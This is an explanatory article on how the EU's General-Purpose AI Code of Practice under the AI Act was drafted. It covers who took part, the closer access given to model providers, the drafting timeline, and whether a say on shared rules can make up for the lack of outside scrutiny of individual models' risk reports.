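# Who shaped the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and whether a say on the rules can replace scrutiny of individual models

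## What the Code is and what legal effect it has

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that now supervises these developers, organised the drafting, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

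About a thousand people took part in the Code's drafting process, including model developers, civil society groups, academics and rightsholders. They could comment on the rules but did not gain a right to see how a developer applies them to a particular model. Under the Code, the developer of one of the most capable models gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why that model's risks are acceptable. Nobody else has a right to read the report in full. Whether a say on shared rules can make up for the lack of outside scrutiny of individual models depends partly on whose comments carried weight in the drafting and partly on how much the finished rules settle.

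### The duties in the AI Act

A provider, in the Act's terms, is the company or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, every provider must do four things:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request
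- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

The two documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. The training summary is the only document providers must publish, and it covers data, not safety.

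The European Commission describes systemic risk, in plain language, as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Providers of such models have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

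The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a threshold of 10^23 operations, a hundredth as many, for a model that can generate language to count as general-purpose. Training compute is a rough proxy for risk because it doesn't measure the harm a model could do. The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, and it is reviewing that figure.

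These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties a year later.

### Why the law left the detail to a code

Articles 53 and 55 set out what a provider must achieve but mostly leave open how. For example, the law requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not list tests to run or define an acceptable level of risk. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) point out that providers can meet such general duties by different technical means, and they give copyright as an example. Rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of protected works in training, while providers wanted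 more freedom. Because the law was uncertain, the Code could have accommodated either approach. The Code's drafters therefore had to choose between positions that the legislature had left open, as well as fill in technical detail.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each proposed some, but neither proposed codes of practice. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper in which they opposed binding "un-tested norms" for such models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The institutions then added codes of practice to the text during their closing negotiations. The paper probably influenced that decision, though there is no public record of the talks to confirm this.

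A code was also faster to produce than a harmonised standard, the EU's usual instrument for turning general product duties into technical requirements. When the Code came out, the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models.

### Who may take part, and what the authorities must assess

The Act gives outsiders little right to be heard. Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite" all providers and the relevant national authorities to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and others, such as independent experts and downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model), "may support the process". Under the explanatory text in Recital 116, in the Commission's online edition, the AI Office also "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and other experts.

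Under this wording, the AI Office could have run a much narrower process than the one it chose. In its summer call, the European Commission (2024) asked model providers, downstream providers, other industry bodies, civil society, rightsholders' organisations and academics to express interest in participating in the drawing-up of the Code, although Article 56 uses "participate" only for model providers and authorities. The AI Office was free to decide whether to invite this wider group, so it may narrow the invitation when the Code is revised.

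In the dispute over who had most influence, defenders of closer access for providers can cite Article 56's distinction between participating and supporting. Critics of that access can cite another paragraph of the article, under which the AI Office and the AI Board, a body with one representative from each Member State, must aim to ensure that codes give proper weight to the needs of everyone with a stake in them, "including affected persons". That paragraph does not entitle affected persons to take part in the drafting or provide a test of whether a code has weighed those needs properly.

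Once a code exists, the authorities must assess whether it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, publish that assessment, and keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. The AI Office and the Board published their assessment on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, and found the Code adequate. They compared the Code's text with the two articles and did not examine any models.

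A 2026 amendment to the Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, has since changed the procedure. Under the current *Article 56*, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Since the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, the practical change is that the Board is now an adviser rather than a joint assessor. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The reason given in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) is that codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

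If the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own. This gave providers that disliked the drafts a reason to keep taking part. The final text came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and three weeks before the Commission could have used this power.

### What signing changes

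A provider that signs may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proof. The Commission has also said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. Under *Article 101* (Commission's online edition), the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the size of a fine.

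The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. The Code's statement of objectives, in the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Fines attach to breaches of the Act, not of the Code, so a signatory that drops one of its commitments has not automatically committed an offence. But it can no longer use adherence to the Code as ready-made evidence of compliance, and would presumably have to show in some other way that it met the underlying duty.

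That is where a non-signatory starts. It owes exactly the same duties and must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It may also face more requests for information, because the Commission has no agreed text against which to check it. Meta, the provider of the Llama models, refused to sign, as Marcelin and Apraxine record. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, with a separate entry for xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. (The figure of more than 180 signatories in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) belongs to a different code, on the labelling of AI-generated content.)

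A harmonised standard would give providers a legal benefit that the Code does not, a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies adopt these standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider following one complies with the duties it covers. The Act lets providers rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published". Marcelin and Apraxine expected standards to arrive within a few years.

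The Code is even less like a licence, where an authority examines a product and gives permission before anyone may sell it. Neither the Act nor the Code creates a licensing system for general-purpose models. The provider itself decides that the risks are acceptable and releases the model. A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, provided the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The AI Office can therefore receive the complete reasoning after the public has started using the model.

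Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, require access to a model in order to evaluate it, and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* the day after the powers took effect. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

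### Three chapters and two documents

The Code has three separately authored chapters, each tied to particular duties in the Act. A chapter commits only the providers that sign it.

| Chapter | Duties it covers | Providers it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies (Article 53) | All, except those whose open-source models are exempt |
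| Copyright | Copyright policy (Article 53) | All |
| Safety and Security | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity (Article 55) | Those whose models pose systemic risk |

The AI Office issued a separate template for the public summary of training content. Every provider must use it, whether or not it has signed the Code.

Most of the argument over outside scrutiny concerns the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to a few companies and requires two documents from each signatory. The first is the Safety and Security Framework ("Framework"), in which a provider describes how it assesses and manages systemic risk across its models, including its criteria for judging a risk acceptable. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

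In the Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report"), the provider applies that general approach to a particular model and explains in detail why it concluded that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must handle it under the Act's confidentiality rules.

### A say on the rules and a look at the model

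Suppose a city asks its residents what fire rules apartment buildings should meet, and agrees when some residents ask for wider staircases. A family about to rent a ninth-floor flat has benefited from that consultation, and may have taken part in it, but still does not know whether the staircase in this building is wide enough or whether its fire doors close. Someone other than the landlord has to inspect the building, or at least read the drawings and test records, to find out.

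Commenting on the fire rules corresponds to participation in the rules, which means public or stakeholder input on requirements that apply to every provider. Checking the building corresponds to model-level scrutiny, in which people outside the provider examine the evidence and reasoning about a particular model. The Act allows some model-level scrutiny, since the AI Office is outside the provider. People disagree about whether anyone else needs to do it as well, given how many people had a say on the rules.

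The Code is less specific than a fire rule can be. A fire rule can state the width of a staircase in centimetres, so a resident who reads it knows what the inspector will measure. Under the Code, each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk into its Framework, so even a participant who won every argument in the drafting could not have known what standard a given model would have to meet.

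## How the drafting was run

In July 2024, a few weeks before the AI Act entered into force, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about who would help draft the Code. They understood that the Commission meant to start with model providers alone. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they warned that providers could then "define concrete practices on their own terms" and asked the Commission to also involve civil society, academics and other companies. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, was one of the signatories.

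Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, replied that participation would be through an open call, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). The AI Office published that call on 30 July. The call opened the drafting to all the groups the lawmakers had named and gave providers separate meetings with the people who would write the text.

### The call and its entry conditions

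The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set out the procedure in advance. Everyone the AI Office admitted would belong to the Plenary, which would meet online and divide into four working groups. Participants could join as many groups as they liked, and the AI Office would not pay them for their time.

The conditions for entry depended on the type of applicant:

- Model providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. A company that had released a model elsewhere could qualify by taking genuine steps towards an EU establishment or legal representative.
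- Downstream providers and other industry bodies had to meet a similar test and also show a legitimate interest in the Code.
- Academics and other experts needed proven expertise in at least one working group's subject, but no presence in the EU. Individual experts spoke for themselves, not for their employers.
- Other organisations, including civil society and rightsholder groups, needed an establishment or physical presence in the EU and a legitimate interest. They also had to be representative of a group that the Code would affect.

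Every organisation also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of groups that lobby the EU institutions.

Under these conditions, an American company still preparing to enter the EU market could take part. An American rights group with no European office could not join as a representative of affected people, so it would have had to qualify through its expertise. The AI Office encouraged individual rightsholders and other organisations that represented only themselves to work through an association.

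Applications closed on 25 August, less than four weeks after the call came out. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). The AI Office checked their eligibility using the evidence they sent and public information. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, so the Office probably turned few applicants away, though an organisation could send more than one person.

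### The consultation

On the same day as the call, the AI Office opened a public consultation on the topics the Code would cover. People could respond without joining the Plenary. The consultation was due to close on 10 September, and Euronews (2024) reported that industry groups wanted at least two more weeks. The AI Office extended the deadline by eight days.

The consultation drew 427 submissions. CEPIC (2024), a trade association for picture agencies, attended the kick-off meeting and published the breakdown that the AI Office showed there:

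| Type of respondent | Share of submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Industry | 32% |
| Rightsholders | 25% |
| Civil society | 16% |
| Academia | 13% |
| Others (the remainder) | 14% |

"Industry" here covers many companies that do not develop general-purpose models. Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked the Commission for access to the submissions. The request, *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, refers to 22 documents from model providers and 11 from public authorities. If each document was a separate submission, providers sent about 5% of the total. At least half of the respondents came from start-ups and other organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

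The multiple-choice results were fairly general. For example, about 90% of respondents supported data governance as a way to reduce risk, but that didn't specify what a provider would have to do with its data. Only about half supported the most popular transparency measures. The AI Office had said in the call that the answers would form the basis of the first draft, so the Chairs must have relied mostly on the written answers for anything specific.

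### The working groups and their Chairs

The Plenary first met on 30 September 2024. Only people who had registered by the August deadline could attend (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). By then, the AI Office had chosen the 13 experts who would lead the working groups and write the drafts. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the announcement with their names and backgrounds.

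| Working group | Subject | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk, including model evaluations | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce systemic risk, including cybersecurity | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
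| 4 | Providers' internal risk management and governance, including incident reporting | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Working group 1 produced what became the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The other three produced the Safety and Security chapter, so nine of the 13 Chairs worked on the part of the Code that concerns only a few companies.

The Chairs had volunteered through the same call as everyone else, and the AI Office chose them. Plenary participants did not elect or confirm them. The call's criteria were expertise, the ability to run a large drafting exercise, and independence. Candidates had to declare their interests and have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Past work for a provider did not rule them out, since Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The AI Office also looked for a balance of countries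 and of men and women. Like the participants, the Chairs were unpaid, although the AI Office told them in the call to expect weekly work and some intensive periods. A contractor would help with logistics.

The Chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what participants submitted, but they also had to moderate the discussions and deliver the drafts on time. The final Code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework". That left the Chairs a lot of discretion. They could reject a widely supported proposal because they thought it went beyond the Act, or accept one with few supporters because it filled a gap in the text. In their opening statement to the third draft, they wrote that the provisions of the Act had been their principal guide.

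### One drafting round

Each round began with a draft and a survey for written comments. The working groups then discussed the draft, providers met the Chairs separately, national representatives did the same, and the Chairs reported back to the whole Plenary. The order varied a little. The second round, whose timetable the AI Office published in most detail, ran like this:

1. On 19 December 2024 the AI Office published the draft and opened the survey.
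2. From 13 to 17 January the working groups met, with separate sessions for transparency and copyright.
3. On 15 January the survey closed.
4. In the week of 20 January the Chairs held workshops with providers.
5. In late January they met the AI Board's group on general-purpose AI, which consists of national experts.
6. On 27 January they summarised the round for the Plenary.

By this timetable, the governance meeting came one day after the survey closed and the copyright meeting two days after, so participants in those groups could not use what they heard there in their written comments. In the first and third rounds, the working groups met before the deadline.

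#### Written comments

The survey was long and asked for detailed feedback. Participants could rate each measure in one of four ways, from "close to where it needs to be" to "should be removed in its entirety", then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose indicators for judging whether a provider had carried out the measure. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, keeps a copy of the form, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024).

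The Chairs could have learned little from the ratings alone about whether people wanted a measure made stricter or weaker. A rights group that found it too weak and a provider that found it too strict could both tick the box for substantial editing. The explanations therefore mattered more. Answers on transparency and copyright could run to 2,000 characters each, about 300 words, but answers on the list of systemic risks and on risk assessment were limited to 500 characters each, a short paragraph. Participants could upload supporting documents if they needed more space.

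The form had extra questions for providers only. The AI Office asked them which documentation duties would cost them the most, what they already published, and which information they would prefer the Code not to encourage them to publish.

Each organisation could send only one response, so one with people in several working groups had to combine their views. The survey on the second draft had the same rule, as the copy from COMMUNIA (2025) shows.

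#### Working group meetings

With hundreds of people in an online meeting, only some could speak. In the first round the AI Office planned to invite "a balanced set of stakeholders" from those interested to speak, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement. The rest could ask the Chairs questions and answer polls. Choosing the speakers gave the organisers some influence over which views the group heard, but it also stopped the largest or loudest category of participants from filling the time.

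#### Provider workshops

Providers could attend the working groups like everyone else. The AI Office also invited them to workshops with the Chairs in every round because they were the "main addressees" of the Code and would have to carry it out. To join the workshops, a company had to assess itself against the Act's definition of a provider and supply evidence.

The first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The Chairs planned to lead the discussion with their own questions, some based on providers' consultation answers, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) names the consultation and this workshop as the two bases for the first draft. By then, other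 participants had answered the consultation and attended the kick-off, but the call did not provide for a comparable meeting with them.

The AI Office promised to write minutes of the workshops and share them with everyone in the Plenary. The minutes were to be "high-level", and the discussions were under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Even with complete minutes, other participants would therefore have known which arguments providers made, but not which provider made them. On 19 December the Commission wrote that the minutes "will be shared", so at least some had not been shared by the time of the second draft. How far the AI Office kept its promise later became part of the dispute over the providers' access.

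The call also allowed for workshops on particular topics. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that in the third round the Chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional workshops.

#### Member States and the Parliament

National governments took part through the AI Board. During the first round, the Chairs presented their work to the Board's general-purpose AI group on 27 November and to the full Board on 10 December. The next day they went to the European Parliament, where two committees had a joint working group on the Act, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Public bodies outside the EU that work on AI risk could observe the Plenary.

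### The drafts and the delays

The AI Office originally planned to finish in April 2025. It published three drafts and a final text:

| Version | Published | Written comments closed | Written responses | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 (14 days) | 354 | About a week |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 (27 days) | 336 | None known |
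| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 (19 days) | Not listed separately | About three weeks |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No comment period | None | About ten weeks past the legal deadline |

The response counts come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second comment window was the longest, but it included Christmas and New Year. The Commission referred to either three or four drafting rounds, depending on whether it counted the preparation of the first draft as a round.

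Written comments on the first draft closed on 28 November, and the second draft appeared 21 days later. In that time the 13 Chairs, who were unpaid, had to read 354 responses, some with attachments, and rewrite the text. The next revision took 55 days and the last one 102.

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February. On 21 February the Commission announced on its website that the draft would instead come at the end of the month or in early March, as Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025) reported. The Chairs wanted to ensure that the text reflected the feedback and was legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025).

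The final version missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. In a message that Lexis+ quoted that month, the AI Office told participants it was "prioritising extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)". It also wanted to allow four weeks for comments on the Commission's guidelines, a separate document about which models and companies the rules cover. The AI Office now expected to publish the Code before August.

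The plan included no comment period on the final text. The third draft was the last version on which the whole Plenary could comment, and participants who were not in any later meetings had to wait until 10 July to see what the Chairs had done with their comments. As Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a group of members of the Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, but that nobody had consulted the Parliament on significant late changes.

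### How many people took part

Official figures for participation run from almost 1,000 to more than 1,400. Some of them count different things:

- Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals answered the call in August 2024.
- Nearly 1,000 people attended the kick-off in September.
- Over 1,000 "stakeholders" gave input, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), which came out with the final text.
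- Over 1,400 participants were involved by the end, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. This count includes representatives of the Member States.

The AI Office also used the higher figure in its farewell message to participants, sent the same day as the announcement with the lower figure. CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the message. The Commission did not explain the difference, though late joiners and national officials could account for some of it.

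None of these figures is a number of organisations. Academics and other independent experts joined as individuals, while an organisation could have several representatives, so there must have been far fewer organisations than participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page about the drafting from March 2025, links to a list of them but describes their number only as "high". The 427 consultation submissions are not a substitute, since people could answer the consultation without joining the Plenary. (CEPIC's report on the kick-off also mentions "over 1,000 written submissions", which probably confuses the consultation with the applications to take part.)

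The number of participants is also a poor guide to how many of them commented. About a thousand people took part, but the surveys on the first two drafts drew about 350 responses each, and fewer people than that spoke in meetings. Many participants would have contributed to a joint response from their organisation, so the number who commented was probably higher than the number of responses.

The AI Office counted over 1,600 written submissions in total. The consultation and the first two surveys account for 1,117, which leaves at least 480 for the third draft and anything else the AI Office included. If the total covers only comments on drafts, as the farewell message suggests, the remainder is more than 900. Either way, the third draft probably attracted more responses than the earlier ones.

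Meetings are harder to count. The farewell message gives 18 working group meetings and Plenary sessions open to all types of participant, and the Commission's questions and answers give 40 workshops. There were 22 meetings for particular groups if the 40 include the 18, and 40 if they don't. The AI Office published no breakdown in either source, so these totals cannot show how much of the Chairs' time went to providers.

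### No vote and no individual replies

In its call, the European AI Office asked participants to look for common ground, which it described as essential for reaching consensus. It did not define consensus, and it did not provide for a vote on single measures or on the finished Code. In practice, the Chairs decided when a disagreement had gone on long enough and what the text would say. A vote would also have been a problem, because the result would have depended on how many people from each group had signed up.

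The call gave providers one formal opportunity, at the closing session of the Plenary, to say whether they expected to use the Code. This did not give them a veto, but a voluntary code that no major provider signed would have been of little use to the Commission.

The call also did not require the Chairs to answer each comment. They instead explained their choices in the introductions to the drafts and in the summary sessions. A participant whose proposal disappeared between two drafts could ask about it in a meeting but had no right to a written explanation.

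Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct those reasons from the comments, because the AI Office kept the survey responses confidential under the Vademecum, its rules for participants. It was initially more open about the consultation, telling respondents on the form that their contributions "may be made publicly available" and promising a summary based on aggregated data.

On 8 January 2025, almost four months after the consultation closed, Gorwa asked the Commission for all the original submissions. The Commission extended its deadline once and then missed it. Gorwa offered to accept only the 22 documents from providers, and sent two reminders before the Commission replied with two batches of attachments. The public record of the request does not show whether those attachments contained the submissions.

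Some participants published their consultation responses. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, for instance, posted *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). To find out whose requests changed the Code, readers have to compare such documents with the successive drafts. This comparison misses whatever participants said only in confidential responses or closed meetings.

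### The adequacy assessment

The Chairs' work ended when the Code was published, but providers could not rely on it until the AI Office and the AI Board found it adequate on 1 August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* recorded that the text had twelve commitments.

Through the Board, the Member States had a formal say on the result, which no other group outside the Commission had. The AI Office was assessing a text written by people it had chosen, under a procedure it had designed. Both bodies were checking the text against Articles 53 and 55, so they did not have to decide whether the Chairs had given each group's comments proper weight.

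The procedure in the 2024 call applied only to the first Code. The European Commission has said that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a "streamlined process" for updates. The first review is therefore due by summer 2027.

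## The case that the drafting was open and reasonably balanced

In March 2025, while participants were commenting on the third draft, the European Commission described the drafting on its website as "inclusive and transparent". It wrote that the AI Office made sure everyone in the Plenary had access to the information and could "contribute meaningfully". When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

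A modest defence of the process is that the AI Office let many more people take part than the law required, gave the drafting to independent experts, and worked closely with providers because they would have to carry out the measures. This is harder to dismiss than the claim that the Code was "co-designed", which is too strong because participants commented on a text that the 13 Chairs wrote.

### What the law required

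Defenders of the drafting process can start from Article 56's distinction between participating and supporting. MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi explained it in an interview for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025). He described codes of practice as "co-regulatory instruments", which a regulator develops together with the companies it regulates. On his reading of the Act, providers were to develop this code with contributions from others, whose involvement the European Parliament had pushed for.

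Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, said the design "could be seen as a compromise" because the AI Office had included civil society, "which the AI Act did not make mandatory", and had also given providers direct access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which quotes him, is an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that thinks providers used their access to weaken the Code. Farrell was describing how the design could be defended rather than endorsing it.

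The Act didn't require the AI Office to involve providers either. The Office therefore made two separate choices when it admitted civil society and held workshops for providers. Admitting civil society did not legally oblige it to hold the workshops, so the workshops need their own justification.

Still, the Act would have allowed the drafting to start with only providers involved, which members of the Parliament had warned against. Civil society did well compared with that, but this is a low standard for balance because any involvement at all would have met it.

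### Why providers got closer access

The AI Office's justification was that providers are the Code's "main addressees". The nine Chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, according to their closing statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Chairs could realistically question each of those companies about how a measure would work, but not every other participant.

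Laura Caroli set out the argument from practical knowledge in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published in early 2025. She thought that drafting together with industry would help ensure that the commitments worked for all operators, and she found two problem cases in the second draft:

- Signatories would consider assigning extra engineering and support staff to research teams, without increasing the workload of their existing safety researchers. Caroli called this "laudable but very intrusive", and thought that at best only large companies could do it.
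- Providers would have to ensure that downstream providers evaluated a model as rigorously as they had themselves. The Act gives downstream providers only a role in sharing information, so Caroli saw this as a new obligation in all but name.

A company's managers would quickly notice the problem with the staffing measure, and anyone who knows the Act could find the legal problem with the downstream measure. Caroli found both from outside the industry, so providers were not the only people who could tell the Chairs that a measure might not work.

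She also warned that a code made "against" industry would "have no legitimacy". This confuses usefulness with legitimacy. The Code needed providers to sign it to be useful, which is a good reason to listen to them, but their signatures don't show that rightsholders, or people whom a model might harm, have reason to accept the result.

Relying on providers to say what is feasible is also a problem, because a provider that calls a measure unworkable probably knows more than the Chairs do but also saves money if they believe it. Competition helps somewhat, since a company will struggle to call a measure impossible if a rival has already adopted it. It helps much less when all the companies would prefer a lighter duty.

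Other participants have practical knowledge too. Rightsholders know whether a technical opt-out works on their own websites, and downstream providers know whether they can build a product from the documentation they receive. The argument therefore supports technical sessions with these groups as well as with model providers. It applies less to questions such as which risks every provider must assess, where engineering is only part of the answer.

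Mixed workshops were possible, since the AI Office held them for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The first ones brought together providers, developers of detection tools, civil society and researchers, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

### The Chairs' account of their work

Providers could argue for changes to the Code but not write them in themselves. The European Commission published the third draft in March 2025. In their opening statement to it, the Chairs listed their own independence, "including absence of financial interests", among the key features of the process. They described the feedback as "extremely helpful" and said it had led to substantial changes.

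They also published the principles that guided their drafting. The principle of proportionality, for example, required a measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and not excessively burdensome. Outsiders could check a measure against this test, although people will disagree about what burden is excessive.

Zacherl (2025), one of the Vice-Chairs, put the full text on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*, to make it easier to follow. The site includes two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer, which the Chairs wrote in response to questions from many participants. This partly made up for the lack of individual replies, at least where enough people had asked the same thing.

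The Chairs were fairly open about the limits of the process. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, they acknowledged the "short timeframe" between receiving comments and publishing the draft. Three months later they wrote that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version and that they needed more time to consult and deliberate.

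In their closing statement, issued when the Code came out, the Safety and Security Chairs wrote that their chapter had gone through several rounds of drafting with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They said this had "required making difficult trade-offs and dealing with challenging legal constraints". They considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

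The Chairs did not say which trade-offs they had made or who had lost out, and they did not list the legal constraints. One constraint is clear from the Code's purpose. Because the Code shows how to comply with duties already in the Act, the Chairs could not add a new duty, however many participants wanted it. Whistleblower protection may be an example, since the Chairs named it as a gap that other EU legal frameworks would need to fill. For most rejected proposals, an outsider can't tell from the statement whether the law ruled them out or the Chairs found another group's objections more persuasive.

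The Chairs' financial independence is good evidence that they did not stand to gain from a weaker text, but it doesn't show that they were free from pressure. Bertuzzi thought the drafters were under "immense political pressure", at a time when the Commission wanted companies to sign in order to show that the Act was not holding back innovation.

### What participants thought of the result

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* is probably the most favourable account by a participant. Large technology companies founded the non-profit in 2016. It joined the plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. It found that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations, called the efforts to respond to feedback "impressive", and saw the process as "a valuable precedent for collaborative AI governance".

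It was particularly pleased that the final text covered a wider range of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and required external evaluations of some models. It still wanted more detail on what providers should publish and legal protection for evaluators.

This is evidence that participants who weren't model providers could see their proposals adopted. But other groups had also pressed for the code to cover fundamental rights, so a match between one organisation's recommendations and the final text can't show whose comments made the difference. Partnership on AI is also not a typical civil society group, given who founded it.

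WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and technology, liked the final Code much more than the process behind it. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it called the Code a significant step towards accountability and fundamental rights, but criticised the "closed-doors process conducted with industry" and asked for inclusive procedures in future. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, members of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, who had signed the lawmakers' letter of July 2024, and Michael McNamara welcomed the Code as a "compromise" but worried about its implementation.

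After speaking to many of those involved, Bertuzzi concluded that "no one is happy". By his account, civil society was "mildly happy" with the last version, rightsholders were not particularly happy, and providers were the least happy. He thought this usually meant either that the parties had reached a compromise or that nobody could have met their expectations.

Widespread complaints are weak evidence of balance, however. A group that got most of what it wanted can still complain about the rest, and providers had an incentive to keep complaining while the Commission was seeking their signatures.

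### Compared with technical standards

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the main alternative to a code, a harmonised standard, was poorly suited to the Act's short timeline. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that a good standard can take up to four years to develop, and that the companies and civil society organisations working on it volunteer their time.

Serving on a standards committee for several years is much easier for a large company, which can pay an engineer to attend throughout. A consumer group with one or two people following AI policy would struggle to spare one of them for that long. The Code took just over eleven months from the open call to publication, and participants could follow it online, so joining was probably more realistic for a small organisation than joining a standards committee.

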